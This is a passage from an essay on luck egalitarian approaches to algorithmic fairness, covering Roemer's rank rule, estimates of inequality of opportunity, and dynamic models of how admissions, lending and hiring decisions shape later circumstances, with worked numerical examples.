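Roemer's rank rule directly addresses this argument by allowing effort to depend on circumstances. A pupil who studies for 2 hours at the bad school counts as trying as hard as one who studies for 3 hours at the good school, if each holds the same rank within their own school. The rule therefore corrects all 20 points.

Moramarco gives this as a reason to prefer ranks to direct measures such as education and working hours. Even with ranks, the cause of much of the income inequality in his Belgian data remains unclear. He compared every pair of people with different incomes to see whether the poorer one had worse circumstances, a lower rank, or both. Pairs in which the poorer person had both accounted for 53% of income inequality, and the data do not show which of the two made the difference. Pairs in which the poorer person had better circumstances but a lower rank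 accounted for 20%. The clearest injustices, in which the poorer person had a higher rank but worse circumstances, accounted for only 2%.

The ranks depend on which types the university recognizes. Suppose that half of group A had to look after younger siblings after school, and that nobody in group B did. Of these 500 carers, 400 have scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, and 100 have scores spread evenly from 60 to 80. For the other 500 applicants in group A, the numbers are reversed. Group A's scores as a whole are still spread evenly from 40 to 80.

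With group A as a single type, the cut-off is 64. If the university treats carers as a type of their own and still admits the top 40% of each type, the results change:

| | Group A as one type | Carers as a separate type |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for carers | 64 | 55 |
| Cut-off for others in group A | 64 | 70 |
| Carers admitted | 80 | 200 |
| Others in group A admitted | 320 | 200 |
| Rank of a carer with a score of 58 | 45th percentile | 72nd percentile |
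| Rank of a non-carer with a score of 68 | 70th percentile | 52nd percentile |

Although nobody's score or behaviour has changed, 120 carers gain a place and 120 other applicants lose one. With one type, the applicant who scored 68 is judged to have tried harder than the carer who scored 58, but with two types that judgement is reversed.

The rule ranks people only against others of their own type, so it treats every difference between two people of the same type as effort. If the application form doesn't ask about caring, afternoons spent looking after a small brother lower an applicant's rank just as afternoons spent watching television would. If the university recognizes no circumstances, its 2,000 applicants form one type and the top 40% are those who score above 74, so the rank rule produces the common cut-off it was meant to replace. If the university recognizes so many circumstances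 that each applicant is a separate type, there is nobody to rank an applicant against, and no difference counts as effort.

Types become too small to use long before that. Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023) point out in *The roots of inequality* that ten circumstances with three possible values each define 59,049 types, almost 30 times the number of applicants in the example.

Roemer suggests that each society decide through politics which factors count as circumstances, and he offers no fixed list. This is reasonable for a health ministry or a school system, which voters can hold to account, but less convincing for a bank or a software company, which chooses its model's features without consulting anyone.

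A survey suggests that the public would not judge whether it is fair to use a fact solely by whether people have a choice about it, as a luck egalitarian would. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) reports the views of 576 people on using various facts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers explained the answers with eight considerations, including whether a person has any choice about the fact, how relevant it is and how reliable it is. From a respondent's views on all eight, they could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether that respondent would think it fair to use the fact. But respondents often disagreed with one another, so a political process would have to settle disputes about which facts are fair to use.

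### How much of income circumstances predict

Economists have a more modest aim than sorting each person's life into luck and choice. They estimate how much of the inequality in a whole population circumstances can predict. Write C for a person's recorded circumstances and y for their income:

y = E(y | C) + ε

The first term on the right is the average income of people with the same circumstances. Economists divide the inequality of these averages by the inequality of actual incomes to get the share of inequality that the recorded circumstances predict. The remainder, ε, contains effort and every circumstance the survey left out, so economists treat the share as a lower bound on inequality of opportunity.

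The share can also come out too high. A model with too many circumstances for the size of the sample fits accidents in the data and mistakes them for the effects of background. Researchers used to balance these two errors by choosing the circumstances and the formula themselves. Brunori and colleagues proposed leaving the choice to an algorithm called a regression tree, which works as follows:

1. Test whether each circumstance is associated with income, and pick the one with the strongest evidence of an association.
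2. Split the sample in two at the value of that circumstance that best separates the incomes.
3. Repeat both steps within each part, and stop when no association passes a test of statistical significance.

Each final group is a type, and its average income is the prediction for its members. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, here 200, each built from a random part of the sample.

Brunori and colleagues tried this on a 2011 survey of 31 European countries, using people aged 30 to 60 and circumstances such as their parents' education, occupation and country of birth. They fitted each method to two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. Forests predicted best; the squared errors of a conventional regression were 7.8% larger on average. The regression estimate of inequality of opportunity was higher than the forest estimate in 21 of the 31 countries. Sweden and the Netherlands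 had about the same estimated inequality as Germany and France under the regression, but much less under the forest.

The choices researchers make by hand can greatly affect the results. Three earlier studies had used the same survey, and the correlation between two of their country rankings was only 0.09, although those two also defined income differently. The forest's ranking was much closer to other data on how closely children's earnings follow their parents'. For the ten countries with such data, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the earlier studies.

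This is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing circumstances, as Brunori and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes the types depend on the size of the survey. In Brunori and colleagues' simulations, forests gave estimates that were too low in small samples because the significance tests missed real differences. So when too few people take part, a circumstance can end up in the same remainder as effort even though the survey recorded it.

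If the circumstances in a dataset account for only a small share of income inequality, it doesn't follow that people are responsible for the rest, because the data may leave out other circumstances. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) uses a 2023 survey of 22,491 people in Spain. Eight circumstances, including sex, parents' education and the family's finances when the person was about 14, account for between 8.4% and 9.6% of income inequality, depending on the index and the algorithm. Using all 15 circumstances in the survey makes almost no difference. An earlier Spanish study that also had data on people's schools, their siblings and their parents' cultural capital put the share at 17.7%. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the extra circumstances may not explain the whole difference.

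Researchers disagree even about whether age counts as a circumstance. Nobody chooses their age, and income varies a lot with it. Brunori and colleagues leave it out because differences between age groups even out over a lifetime. Another team, whose results the Spanish paper cites, included it and found that it was the largest contributor to inequality of opportunity in Spanish earnings, at about 40%. The right choice depends on whether one compares people's incomes in one year or over their whole lives, and philosophers disagree about how much of a life to look at.

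The broadest figures come from *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility (GEOM)*, a database led by the London School of Economics and the University of Bari that covers 72 countries and 196 household surveys. The accompanying paper, *Global estimates of opportunity and mobility* (2026), finds that unequal opportunities account for 40.9% of income inequality on average. Its preferred estimates range from 18.9% in Denmark in 2011 to 76.7% in South Africa in 2017, and the latest for the United States is 41.6%. A forest estimate for Spain from the same database is 16.8%, below the lowest preferred estimate, so the choice of measure evidently matters a great deal here too.

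This is good evidence that background matters, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a gap between groups as the result of free choice. It is much less useful for deciding about one applicant. In principle, recording another circumstance can only raise the share of inequality that circumstances explain, so the estimate for a population is a minimum. But a person's rank can move in either direction when another circumstance is recorded, as the case of the applicant with a score of 68 showed when the university began to ask about caring.

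### The employer's objection

An employer could object that how applicants acquired their skills is not its concern. It wants to know who will do the job well, and a skill acquired through good luck is just as useful to it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* calls the ideal behind this objection "formal" equality of opportunity. This ideal is close to the system of natural liberty that Rawls thought unjust, though it was great moral progress compared with hereditary privilege.

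The separate cut-offs in the admissions example cost the university about 25 graduates, and Roemer himself makes an exception to his rule for surgeons.

The classic reply is Bernard Williams's example of a warrior society, where any child may compete to become a warrior but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. The contest may well pick the best fighters, so the employer may well be right about performance, but it does not follow that the children had a fair chance. The example is a strong argument for feeding and training all the children, but it less clearly gives a weak fighter a claim to a place in the army.

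Another reply is that the employer's test may fail by the employer's own standard, because a test that is less accurate for some groups than for others does not pick the best-qualified people. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and argues, following the philosopher Joseph Fishkin, that it underestimates students who could not afford to prepare for it. Where this is true, correcting for background improves the prediction, and the employer has no reason to object. But a test can also overestimate people, as the credit scores that Bakker and colleagues studied did with Black borrowers. In the admissions example, the scores are accurate for everyone, so this reply does not help group A.

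Kuppler and colleagues' distinction between prediction and decision tasks answers part of the objection. The prediction task is to estimate something unknown about a person, and the decision task is to determine who should get what based on that estimate. An employment agency, for example, might predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months and then apply a separate rule to allocate places on a training programme. The agency can use every qualification, earned or not, to make the prediction and then account for luck in the allocation rule.

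A luck egalitarian therefore doesn't have to ask the university for a worse prediction. The university can estimate each applicant's chance of finishing as accurately as possible and then apply cut-offs of 64 and 84. This answers the complaint that fairness deprives employers of information they need. The complaint that fairness reduces the number of graduates remains, since the cut-offs, not the prediction, result in 25 fewer graduates.

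### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could find out. If a lottery moved pupils from bad schools to good ones, researchers could see whether those pupils began to study for 3 hours instead of 2. If they did, the school explains the difference in hours, and if not, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the family or the pupils' own priorities.

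Economists could also estimate inequality of opportunity for the same people with both a short list of circumstances and a much longer one, for instance by linking a survey to school and health records. This would show how much of the inequality left unexplained by the short list comes from other circumstances, without the differences in samples and methods that make the Spanish studies hard to compare.

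The most useful evidence on the employer's objection is what happens after selection. The university could check whether students from group A with a score of 64 finish only 64% of the time once they have the same teachers as everyone else. If they finished more often, their scores would have understated their prospects, and the disadvantage of the lower cut-off would shrink or disappear.

Other disagreements would remain even then. One is about how strongly to dislike unequal opportunity. Wienand and colleagues found that clear rankings of American regions and generations are rare, even among planners who differ only slightly on this. What people should be held responsible for is also a moral question. Two universities could know exactly how a bad school changes both the hours that pupils study and what they gain from each hour, and one could still add 8 points to their scores while the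 other added 20.

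## The objection that circumstances are taken as given

Both of those universities take the bad school as given. They disagree about how many points to add for it, but neither does anything beyond adding them. The central objection to luck egalitarian tests of algorithms is to this shared assumption. Such a test corrects for circumstances that earlier decisions produced, but it doesn't assess those decisions or how the present decision will help to produce later circumstances.

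### The warrior society

Bernard Williams made the first half of this objection in *The Idea of Equality*, long before anyone applied it to algorithms. In his example of a warrior society, reformers let everyone compete to become a warrior, but a few wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors because the poor don't get enough to eat. The wealthy families say they exclude people for being weak, not poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

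Williams thought most people would find this answer feeble, because everyone knows why the poor are weak, and society could do something about it. Equal opportunity therefore requires both relevant criteria and, as far as reform can provide it, an equal chance for people from all sections of society to meet them.

Williams made the same point about two children, Smith and Jones, who face the same selection at age eleven. Smith grew up in favourable conditions, and Jones in unfavourable but curable ones. Williams regarded these conditions as "part of what is done to" the children, not part of the children themselves.

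This goes further than the correction in the admissions example. A university that lowers the cut-off for group A to 64 accepts that the group's applicants are not responsible for the 20 points they lost. But it still treats the loss as a fixed fact about them, whereas Williams sees it as the result of a policy that somebody could change. An applicant's record may include the quality of their school but not who sets the school's budget.

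### Before and after the contest

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this kind of argument against fairness research. They start from three domains of equal opportunity described by Joseph Fishkin, who is best known for his work on "bottlenecks", the narrow points people must pass through to reach many valued positions:

- the decision points at which people get jobs, loans or university places
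- the opportunities to develop, such as schooling, that make people able to compete
- the whole set of opportunities that people have over a lifetime

Formal equality of opportunity, which judges everyone on their relevant qualifications, applies only to the first domain. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that this leaves a "before" problem and an "after" problem. Before a contest, people can use their privileges to become better qualified, as the warriors' children do. After it, the winners get training and experience that help them win the next one, while the losers fall further behind.

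*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, an earlier paper by the same three authors, shows how the two problems combine. Suppose an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior job comes up, a formally fair competition will tend to favour men, because they have the better records. Over time, the difference in qualifications seems to explain why men hold the senior jobs, which hides the original discrimination. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". Lending can work similarly. A borrower with bad credit pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and a default makes the next loan more expensive.

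The "after" problem can arise without any discrimination. Chambers (2006), in *Each Outcome is Another Opportunity*, imagines two 18-year-olds, Jeremy and Jason, who have similar talents and backgrounds and work equally hard. Both apply to Oxford, but places are scarce and only Jeremy gets in. He receives more teaching, then a better first job with better training, which make him the stronger candidate for every later job. By retirement he has a much higher position and has earned much more. The two men made the same choices throughout, so their choices cannot justify the gap.

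Chambers observes that egalitarians trace people's advantages back as far as bedtime stories, but often lose interest after a "Moment of Equal Opportunity", typically at 18. A fairness test for an admissions model is limited in the same way, because it corrects for what happened before the decision but not for what happens afterwards.

### One decision and a sequence

The objection can be put formally. In Heidari and colleagues' framework, z stands for the features for which a person is not accountable, and h for the model. The test takes z as given:

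z does not depend on h

A different model would admit different people, but everyone's z would stay the same. Now suppose there are several rounds of decisions. Let z_t be a person's circumstances in round t, and D_t the decision about them, including any support that comes with it. Then

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, D_t)

The rounds can be stages in one life, as they are for Jeremy and Jason, or successive generations of a family.

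Fairness researchers know about this limitation. Baumann lists it among the shortcomings of most fairness criteria. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) calls the usual measures "static snapshots" and notes growing interest in models with feedback.

Extending the admissions example shows what a snapshot can miss. North College and South College each have their own 2,000 applicants, exactly like those in the example, and both use the cut-offs of 64 and 84. Each therefore admits 400 people from each group. Until now, an applicant's chance of finishing the degree has depended only on their score, but suppose it also depends on the college. North gives its students tutoring and grants, and all 400 from group A graduate. South offers neither, and only 200 of its 400 do. To keep things simple, all group B students graduate at both colleges.

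Every applicant later has one child. The children of group A's graduates are born into group B, which has good schools, and all other children are born into their parent's group.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group A | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Admitted from group B | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Graduates from group A | 400 | 200 |
| Children who start life in group A | 600 | 800 |

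A one-shot test of admissions does not distinguish the two colleges. Both satisfy statistical parity and the rank rule, because they admit everyone above the 60th percentile of each group. Repeating the test in every generation would not distinguish them either. If both colleges keep admitting the top 40% of each group, with the same results, they will pass every time, even though group A will have 216 members after three generations at North and 512 at South.

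The example assumes that group B has room for everyone who qualifies. If the number of places at good schools were fixed, each family that moved up would push another down. The colleges would then affect which families were in group A, but not how many.

### Looking back and looking forward

Arif Khan and colleagues classify four doctrines by whether they ask only for fair contests or also for fair life chances, and by whether they look back at people's past or forward to their prospects:

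| | Looks back at people's past | Looks forward to their prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only for fair contests | Formal equality of opportunity | "Formal-plus" equality of opportunity |
| Also asks for fair life chances | Luck egalitarianism | Rawls's principle |

In the admissions example, the formal doctrine supports the common cut-off of 74, which rewards the qualifications people already have. "Formal-plus" is Fishkin's term for correcting a test that underestimates how well some groups will do. The scores in the example are accurate, so formal-plus also gives a cut-off of 74. The luck egalitarian doctrine, in the form of the rank rule, gives cut-offs of 64 and 84.

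Rawls thought that equally talented people should have equal prospects of success. Arif Khan and colleagues take this to mean that a university should admit people of the same rank from both groups and also give those from the disadvantaged group extra resources, such as tutoring and scholarships. Otherwise these students would have to work much harder to do equally well. By this classification, South is a luck egalitarian college and North is a Rawlsian one.

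The objection fairly describes the rank rule when a university applies it to a single round of admissions, but it is less convincing as a description of luck egalitarianism. The effects of a bad school continue after a student arrives at university, and the student is still not responsible for them. A luck egalitarian therefore has the same reason to pay for tutoring as to lower the cut-off.

Arif Khan and colleagues mainly object that Heidari and colleagues reduce substantive doctrines, which require fair chances to become qualified, to separate tests at each decision point. The objection is justified, because Heidari and colleagues explain that substantive equality of opportunity moves the start of the competition earlier and requires fair access to qualifications, yet their definitions apply to people who already have or lack those qualifications.

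However, the critics apply this objection unevenly. They reject the claim that statistical parity, equalized odds and equal accuracy express Rawls's principle, but accept Heidari and colleagues' account of Roemer and its application to predictions. Their own luck egalitarian procedure, which first adjusts people's qualifications for past disadvantage and then holds the contest, is also a test at one decision point.

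### Base rates as a sign of unequal lives

Arif Khan and colleagues also reinterpret the impossibility theorem. They associate predictive value parity with the formal doctrine, which rewards past performance, and equal error rates with formal-plus, which aims to estimate future performance accurately. They treat base rates as a proxy for life chances. On their reading, the theorem means that if people's life chances were unequal, no contest can both reward their past qualifications and accurately estimate their future success. A conflict between the two measures is then a sign that something went wrong before the contest.

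This is useful advice if it leads a university to look at the schools, but it has a problem as an interpretation of the theorem. In the admissions example, the score is both a record of past performance and an exact estimate of the chance of finishing, so rewarding the past and predicting the future rank applicants the same way. The two fairness measures still conflict because the base rates are 60% and 80%. They would conflict even if the applicants in group A had gone to good schools and freely chosen to study less.

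Base rates can also move closer together while one group's life chances get worse. Suppose group A's schools deteriorated so much that everyone who would have scored below 60 dropped out before applying. The 500 remaining applicants would have a base rate of 70%, so the gap with group B would shrink from 20 points to 10.

Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate a base rate with the share of female candidates who receive a job offer. The equivalent here is the share of each group that gets a place, which is 40% for both groups at both colleges. Used this way, the proxy would not show the difference between North and South.

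### Effort that responds to policy

Defenders of the mathematical tests can reply that these tests are less static than the critics suggest. Roemer allows the distribution of effort within a type to depend on both the policy and the type, and Heidari and colleagues' luck egalitarian definition does the same. If North's promise of support leads pupils in group A to study harder, the rank rule compares them with one another under the new conditions, and any improvement in their results counts in the policy's favour.

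So the framework can represent people who respond to a decision. But Roemer's formula takes the set of types as given, and no policy in it moves anyone from one type to another. The 200 children who start life in group A because their parents went to South rather than North do not affect the test's result.

### Counting success as the benefit

A better reply is that the test used the wrong benefit. The colleges tied because the test counted a place as the benefit, which the framework does not require. Heidari and colleagues leave open what a person's actual utility is, and Roemer's result can be income, life expectancy or the capacity to earn a wage. Suppose the benefit is a degree instead. At North, 40% of each group benefits. At South, 20% of group A and 40% of group B benefit, so South fails.

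But a test like this can lead to a poor remedy, because Heidari and colleagues treat the predictive model as the whole policy. Both colleges use the same model, and South's problem is its lack of support. If South's designers can change only the cut-offs, the best they can do for the worse-off group is to admit about 533 people from group A and 267 from group B, assuming that half of group A's students still fail. Group A would gain 67 graduates and group B would lose 133, leaving each with about 267, while the number of group A's students who fail would rise from 200 to 267. Tutoring like North's, which is not a setting of the model, would give group A 200 more graduates without reducing the number from group B.

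Graduation is also only one stage in a life. Imagine a third college where all 400 students from group A graduate but then can't find work that pays enough for them to live near a good school. Their children stay in group A, which still has 1,000 members. This college would score as high as North on the new test. The test's designers could extend the benefit again to include the schools that graduates' children attend, but this would concede the objection, because the next generation's circumstances would then be among the results of the decision.

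### Whole lives and the next generation

Another reply is that luck egalitarian philosophers never made this mistake. On Arneson's view, for example, fairness depends on the complete set of lives open to a person. Applicants from group A who go to college always earn a degree at North but only half the time at South, so South leaves them with worse possible lives than group B has. This is already unfair under the theory, so no new principle is needed.

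It also supports a complaint by their children, even when the parents are to blame for failing. Roemer and Ünveren (2016), in *Dynamic Equality of Opportunity*, note that one person's effort can become another person's circumstance. They conclude that adults have no right to pass on a special advantage to their children, even one they earned by hard work. Boston Review's *Use with Extreme Caution*, by an economist, makes the same point about choice, with the added examples of teachers and pupils, and of executives and their workers. A one-shot test classifies each fact as circumstance or effort, but a parent's degree can be effort for the parent and circumstance for the child.

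Roemer and Ünveren describe the economic literature on equal opportunity as overwhelmingly static, but their own model spans generations. Each parent has either a white-collar or a blue-collar job. The state and the parents both invest in children's education, and a child's chance of a white-collar job depends on the parent's job and on the gap in total public and private spending on education between the two classes of children. Present policy therefore affects the circumstances into which the next generation is born. Roemer and Ünveren look for the long-run policy that gives the worse-off class of children the best prospects.

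In a simulation of 1,000 economies with randomly chosen parameters, the best policy gave both classes of children equal prospects in only 29.5% of cases. Most often, the best policy was for the state to do nothing. When it spent more on blue-collar children, white-collar parents tended to spend more on their own, which cancelled the effect. In a second version, based on the Nordic countries, only the state could invest, and prospects were equal in a clear majority of cases. An analysis that took private spending on education as given would have missed the main obstacle to equal prospects.

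But not all luck egalitarians would condemn what happened to Jeremy and Jason. If they had the same prospects at 18, a theory like Vallentyne's, which requires only equal initial opportunities, could accept their later inequality. It is also unclear whether Jason's rejection was option luck. Chambers points out that he could have applied somewhere less competitive, which makes his application look like a gamble. But nobody can avoid every competition for jobs and qualifications, so he also resembles someone who lives near a volcano that happens to erupt.

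Those who do condemn the inequality have to keep correcting for luck throughout people's careers, and Chambers argues that this would have serious drawbacks. Banks and hospitals would have to give senior posts to less capable people. The older the candidates were, the harder it would be to separate their merit from their accumulated advantages. Ambitious people might even turn down good opportunities early on, because a privileged record would count against them later. Chambers concludes that egalitarian theories of this kind are inconsistent if they correct for luck at only one moment, and impossible to put into practice if they keep correcting for it.

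These drawbacks arise mainly when employers adjust for background at each appointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes competitive opportunities, where one person's success means another's failure, from non-competitive ones. Students compete for places at North, but not to graduate from it. North's tutoring costs money, but it doesn't require anyone to appoint a less capable person. Chambers's dilemma is therefore strongest for scarce senior posts and weaker for education and training.

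### Theory or translation

Most of the fault lies in how the one-shot test translates luck egalitarianism. The test fixes people's circumstances, counts a place as the benefit and treats the model as the whole policy. Luck egalitarianism requires none of these choices, and Roemer and Ünveren's model shows that it can be expressed mathematically without fixing circumstances.

Some of the fault does lie in the theory. Versions that require only equal prospects at the start can permit large inequalities that grow out of later luck. Roemer's formula has a different defect, which would remain even if a planner applied it to every generation. It uses only the worst result at each rank, so the number of people in each type doesn't affect the result. Suppose the planner judges the next generation by its school scores. Children in group A lose 20 points whether there are 600 of them or 800, so the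 formula gives North and South the same value. Heidari and colleagues' measure, the average of the worst-off group, also leaves out the group's size. Wienand and colleagues' formula, which weights each type by its share of the population, would rank North higher.

The planner could repair Roemer's formula by classifying families by their starting group and counting the next generation's schooling as an outcome. Of the 1,000 families that started in group A, 600 have a child who loses 20 points at North and 800 do at South, so the average loss per family is 12 points at North and 16 at South. This repair is consistent with luck egalitarianism, but it requires following families for a generation, and the planner still has to choose a generation to start from. The families in group A were already there in the first round because of earlier decisions by other people.

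## What models and studies show about decisions that change later circumstances

A fairness test that ignores what happens after a decision misleads people only if the later effects are large or go in an unexpected direction. Since 2017, researchers have built mathematical models to find out when this happens. Most of their results are theorems or simulations about invented populations, and there is much less evidence about real decisions.

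### A lower cut-off without any concern for equality

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, describe a society that cares only about how many people succeed. In every generation it can offer an opportunity, such as a university place, to a share α of its people. Some of them are disadvantaged and the rest are advantaged. Ability, a, runs evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and a person who gets the opportunity has this chance of success:

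Disadvantaged person: σa

Advantaged person: σa + τ

Here σ measures how much ability matters, and τ is the bonus from a better start in life. Each person has one child, whose ability is drawn independently of the parent's. In the simplest version, a disadvantaged person who succeeds moves into the advantaged group, and their descendants stay there. The society multiplies the successes t generations ahead by γ^t, then adds up the results for all generations. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher in a more patient society.

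If only the present generation counted, the best policy would be a single cut-off for everyone, like the 74 in the admissions example. Later generations change this. When a disadvantaged person succeeds, their child starts life with the bonus τ, and so is more likely to succeed too. Call this future gain g, counted in successes. A disadvantaged candidate with a chance p is then the better choice over an advantaged one with a chance q whenever

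p × (1 + g) > q

Suppose the disadvantaged candidate has a 0.50 chance of success and the other candidate has a 0.54 chance. Choosing the disadvantaged candidate gives up 0.04 expected successes today for a 0.50 chance of the future gain, g. This is worthwhile if 0.50 × g is more than 0.04, so g has to be above 0.08.

If the university maximized payoff alone, it would choose the rank rule's cut-offs of 64 and 84 only if each graduate from group A brought a future gain of about 0.31, because 0.64 × 1.31 is about 0.84. With a gain of only 0.1, the best cut-offs for the same 800 places would be about 70 and 78.

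Concern for payoff and concern for unchosen disadvantage can both justify a lower cut-off for disadvantaged people, but they don't generally lead to the same cut-offs. In Heidari and Kleinberg's model, the better start is worth τ, so the rank rule would always set the two cut-offs τ apart. The payoff-maximizing policy never sets them further apart than that, so, as Heidari and Kleinberg point out, it never prefers a disadvantaged person to an advantaged person of higher ability.

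### When the lower cut-off ends

The future gain shrinks as the advantaged group grows. Places are limited, and once there are enough able, advantaged people to fill them, one more makes little difference. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that there is a tipping point. Let φ be the disadvantaged share of the population. The best policy sets a strictly lower cut-off for disadvantaged people when φ is above

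φ* = 1 − (ασ / 2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ / (1 − γ)))

and has no need of one when φ is at or below it. (If the formula gives a number below 0, φ* is 0, and if it gives a number above 1 − α, φ* is 1 − α.) When φ* is 0, the lower cut-off is permanent and the disadvantaged group dwindles towards nothing. Otherwise it is temporary.

As an example, suppose there are places for 20% of the population, σ is 0.6 and τ is 0.4. Patience then makes a large difference:

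| Discount factor γ | Disadvantaged share at which the lower cut-off ends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.98 | It never ends |

More places, or a smaller bonus τ, also make the lower cut-off last longer.

After it ends, in the society with a γ of 0.9, the advantaged 58% of the population can fill every place with people whose chance of success is at least 79%. Even the most able disadvantaged person has a chance of only 60%, so a common cut-off excludes the whole disadvantaged group in that generation and every later one.

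A luck egalitarian could not accept this, since the people left behind did nothing to deserve it. So in the model, luck egalitarianism doesn't follow from a concern for payoff. But the model does show that ignoring later generations can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about performance, because above the tipping point, a society that always picks the people most likely to succeed ends up with fewer successes in total. This weakens the employer's objection that correcting for background must reduce performance, though only for a decision-maker that counts the later gains as its own.

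Families that move up may later fall back, so Heidari and Kleinberg give every child some chance of losing the parent's status and drawing a new one at random from the population. If advantaged families lose their status more often than disadvantaged ones, society drifts towards disadvantage without intervention, so the lower cut-off has to stay in place. In some of their simulations of this case, societies that began with a very large disadvantaged group settled at 60% to 80% disadvantaged, while societies that began with a smaller one got it below 30%. This version of the model may be more realistic for some groups, since Heidari and Kleinberg cite American evidence that advantaged Black people are more likely to move down than advantaged white people.

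The model assumes a single opportunity, a fixed number of places, perfect knowledge of everyone's chances, and no discrimination by race or gender. It also assumes that parents don't respond to the policy, whereas in Roemer and Ünveren's model they do. Heidari and Kleinberg warn against basing conclusions about policy only on models like theirs.

### Loans that help and loans that harm

Failure costs nothing in that model, but a borrower who defaults on a loan ends up worse off than before. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness constraints do to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after one round of lending. They add up the effects over all scores x:

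average change = Σ s(x) × L(x) × Δ(x)

Here s(x) is the share of the group with score x, L(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score that a loan brings them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then helps borrowers on average if their chance of repaying is above two in three. The bank, like the lender described earlier, wants a chance above six in seven. Consider a disadvantaged group in which 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 75% chance, and 60% have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

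| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable) | +7 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −0.5 |

Lending more than the bank would like helps the group at first, because the extra loans go to people who benefit from them on average. Once 40% of the group has loans, each further loan does more harm than good on average, and at 78% the total benefits and harms cancel out.

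Under statistical parity, the bank's lending rate for the disadvantaged group depends on its rate for the advantaged group. Suppose the bank's most profitable policy is to lend to 80% of the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group makes up only a small share of its customers. The bank then loses the least profit by raising the disadvantaged group's rate to nearly 80%, which lowers that group's scores.

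Liu and colleagues prove that both statistical parity and equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Maximizing profit never lowers the average score if the bank is more cautious than borrowers need it to be. Neither constraint is always safer. When one group's score distribution is the other's shifted downwards, equal true positive rates can avoid a harm that statistical parity causes. But they can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, which happens if the bank already reaches a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

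Liu and colleagues also tried the policies on American credit scores from 2003, and the results agreed with the theory. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how lending would affect later scores, so the experiment is not evidence that a fairness constraint has harmed actual borrowers.

The model assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, which fits real credit scores poorly. Liu and colleagues show that fairness constraints are more likely to help a group when the bank underestimates its chance of repaying. But the scores that Bakker and colleagues studied overestimate Black borrowers' chance of repaying, which makes harmful lending more likely.

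As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example above, this would mean lending to 40% of the group if the bank could afford it. However, it is difficult to know how a loan changes a score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that doesn't need a formula for that change. The bank collects data on what happened to earlier applicants, such as their savings rates, and the method uses these data to train a model that avoids later harm with high confidence. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, places the problem within the broader study of predictions that change what they predict.

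This undermines the idea that a loan is always the right compensation, but not the luck egalitarian's complaint about why the group's chances of repaying are so low. Someone with a 50% chance of defaulting would do better with a grant or a lower interest rate, and a lender can't provide either by changing the cut-off.

### Hiring, reputation and effort

Decisions can also change how much people invest in their own skills. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models two groups with the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. Members of a group with a poor reputation pay more for the same training because they have fewer resources.

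Suppose a skilled job pays 10 more than an unskilled one, and two equally able workers come from different groups. The training that employers want would cost the first worker 8 and the second 12, so only the first gets it. An employer who ignores group membership hires the first worker and treats everyone with the same training alike. But the second worker's group keeps its poor reputation, and its next generation faces the same high cost. The unequal outcome can continue forever, even though every hiring decision looks fair.

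Hu and Chen propose requiring statistical parity only in temporary, entry-level jobs. Employers must set a standard for each group that enough of its members can afford to train for, but can hire as they like for permanent jobs. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well, its reputation improves and training becomes cheaper. Hu and Chen prove that the two groups eventually reach the same reputation and stay there. By then employers would hire equally from both groups even without the rule. In Heidari and Kleinberg's impatient society, by contrast, the lower cut-off ends while the groups are still unequal.

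They also prove that this result can leave the disadvantaged group better off, and the other group no worse off, than ignoring group membership would. The proof assumes that employers want more skilled workers than they can find, so someone may end up worse off if good jobs are scarce.

This encouraging result depends on the assumption that success by some members makes training cheaper for the rest. The effect can also go the other way. In 1993, Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury argued that quotas might reduce people's incentive to become qualified, since they could get the job without doing so.

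Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, tried to include both effects in one simulation. They measure effort by ranks, as Roemer does. If a member of group s raises some feature, such as hours of study, from x to x′, then

effort = max(0, Q(x′) − Q(x))

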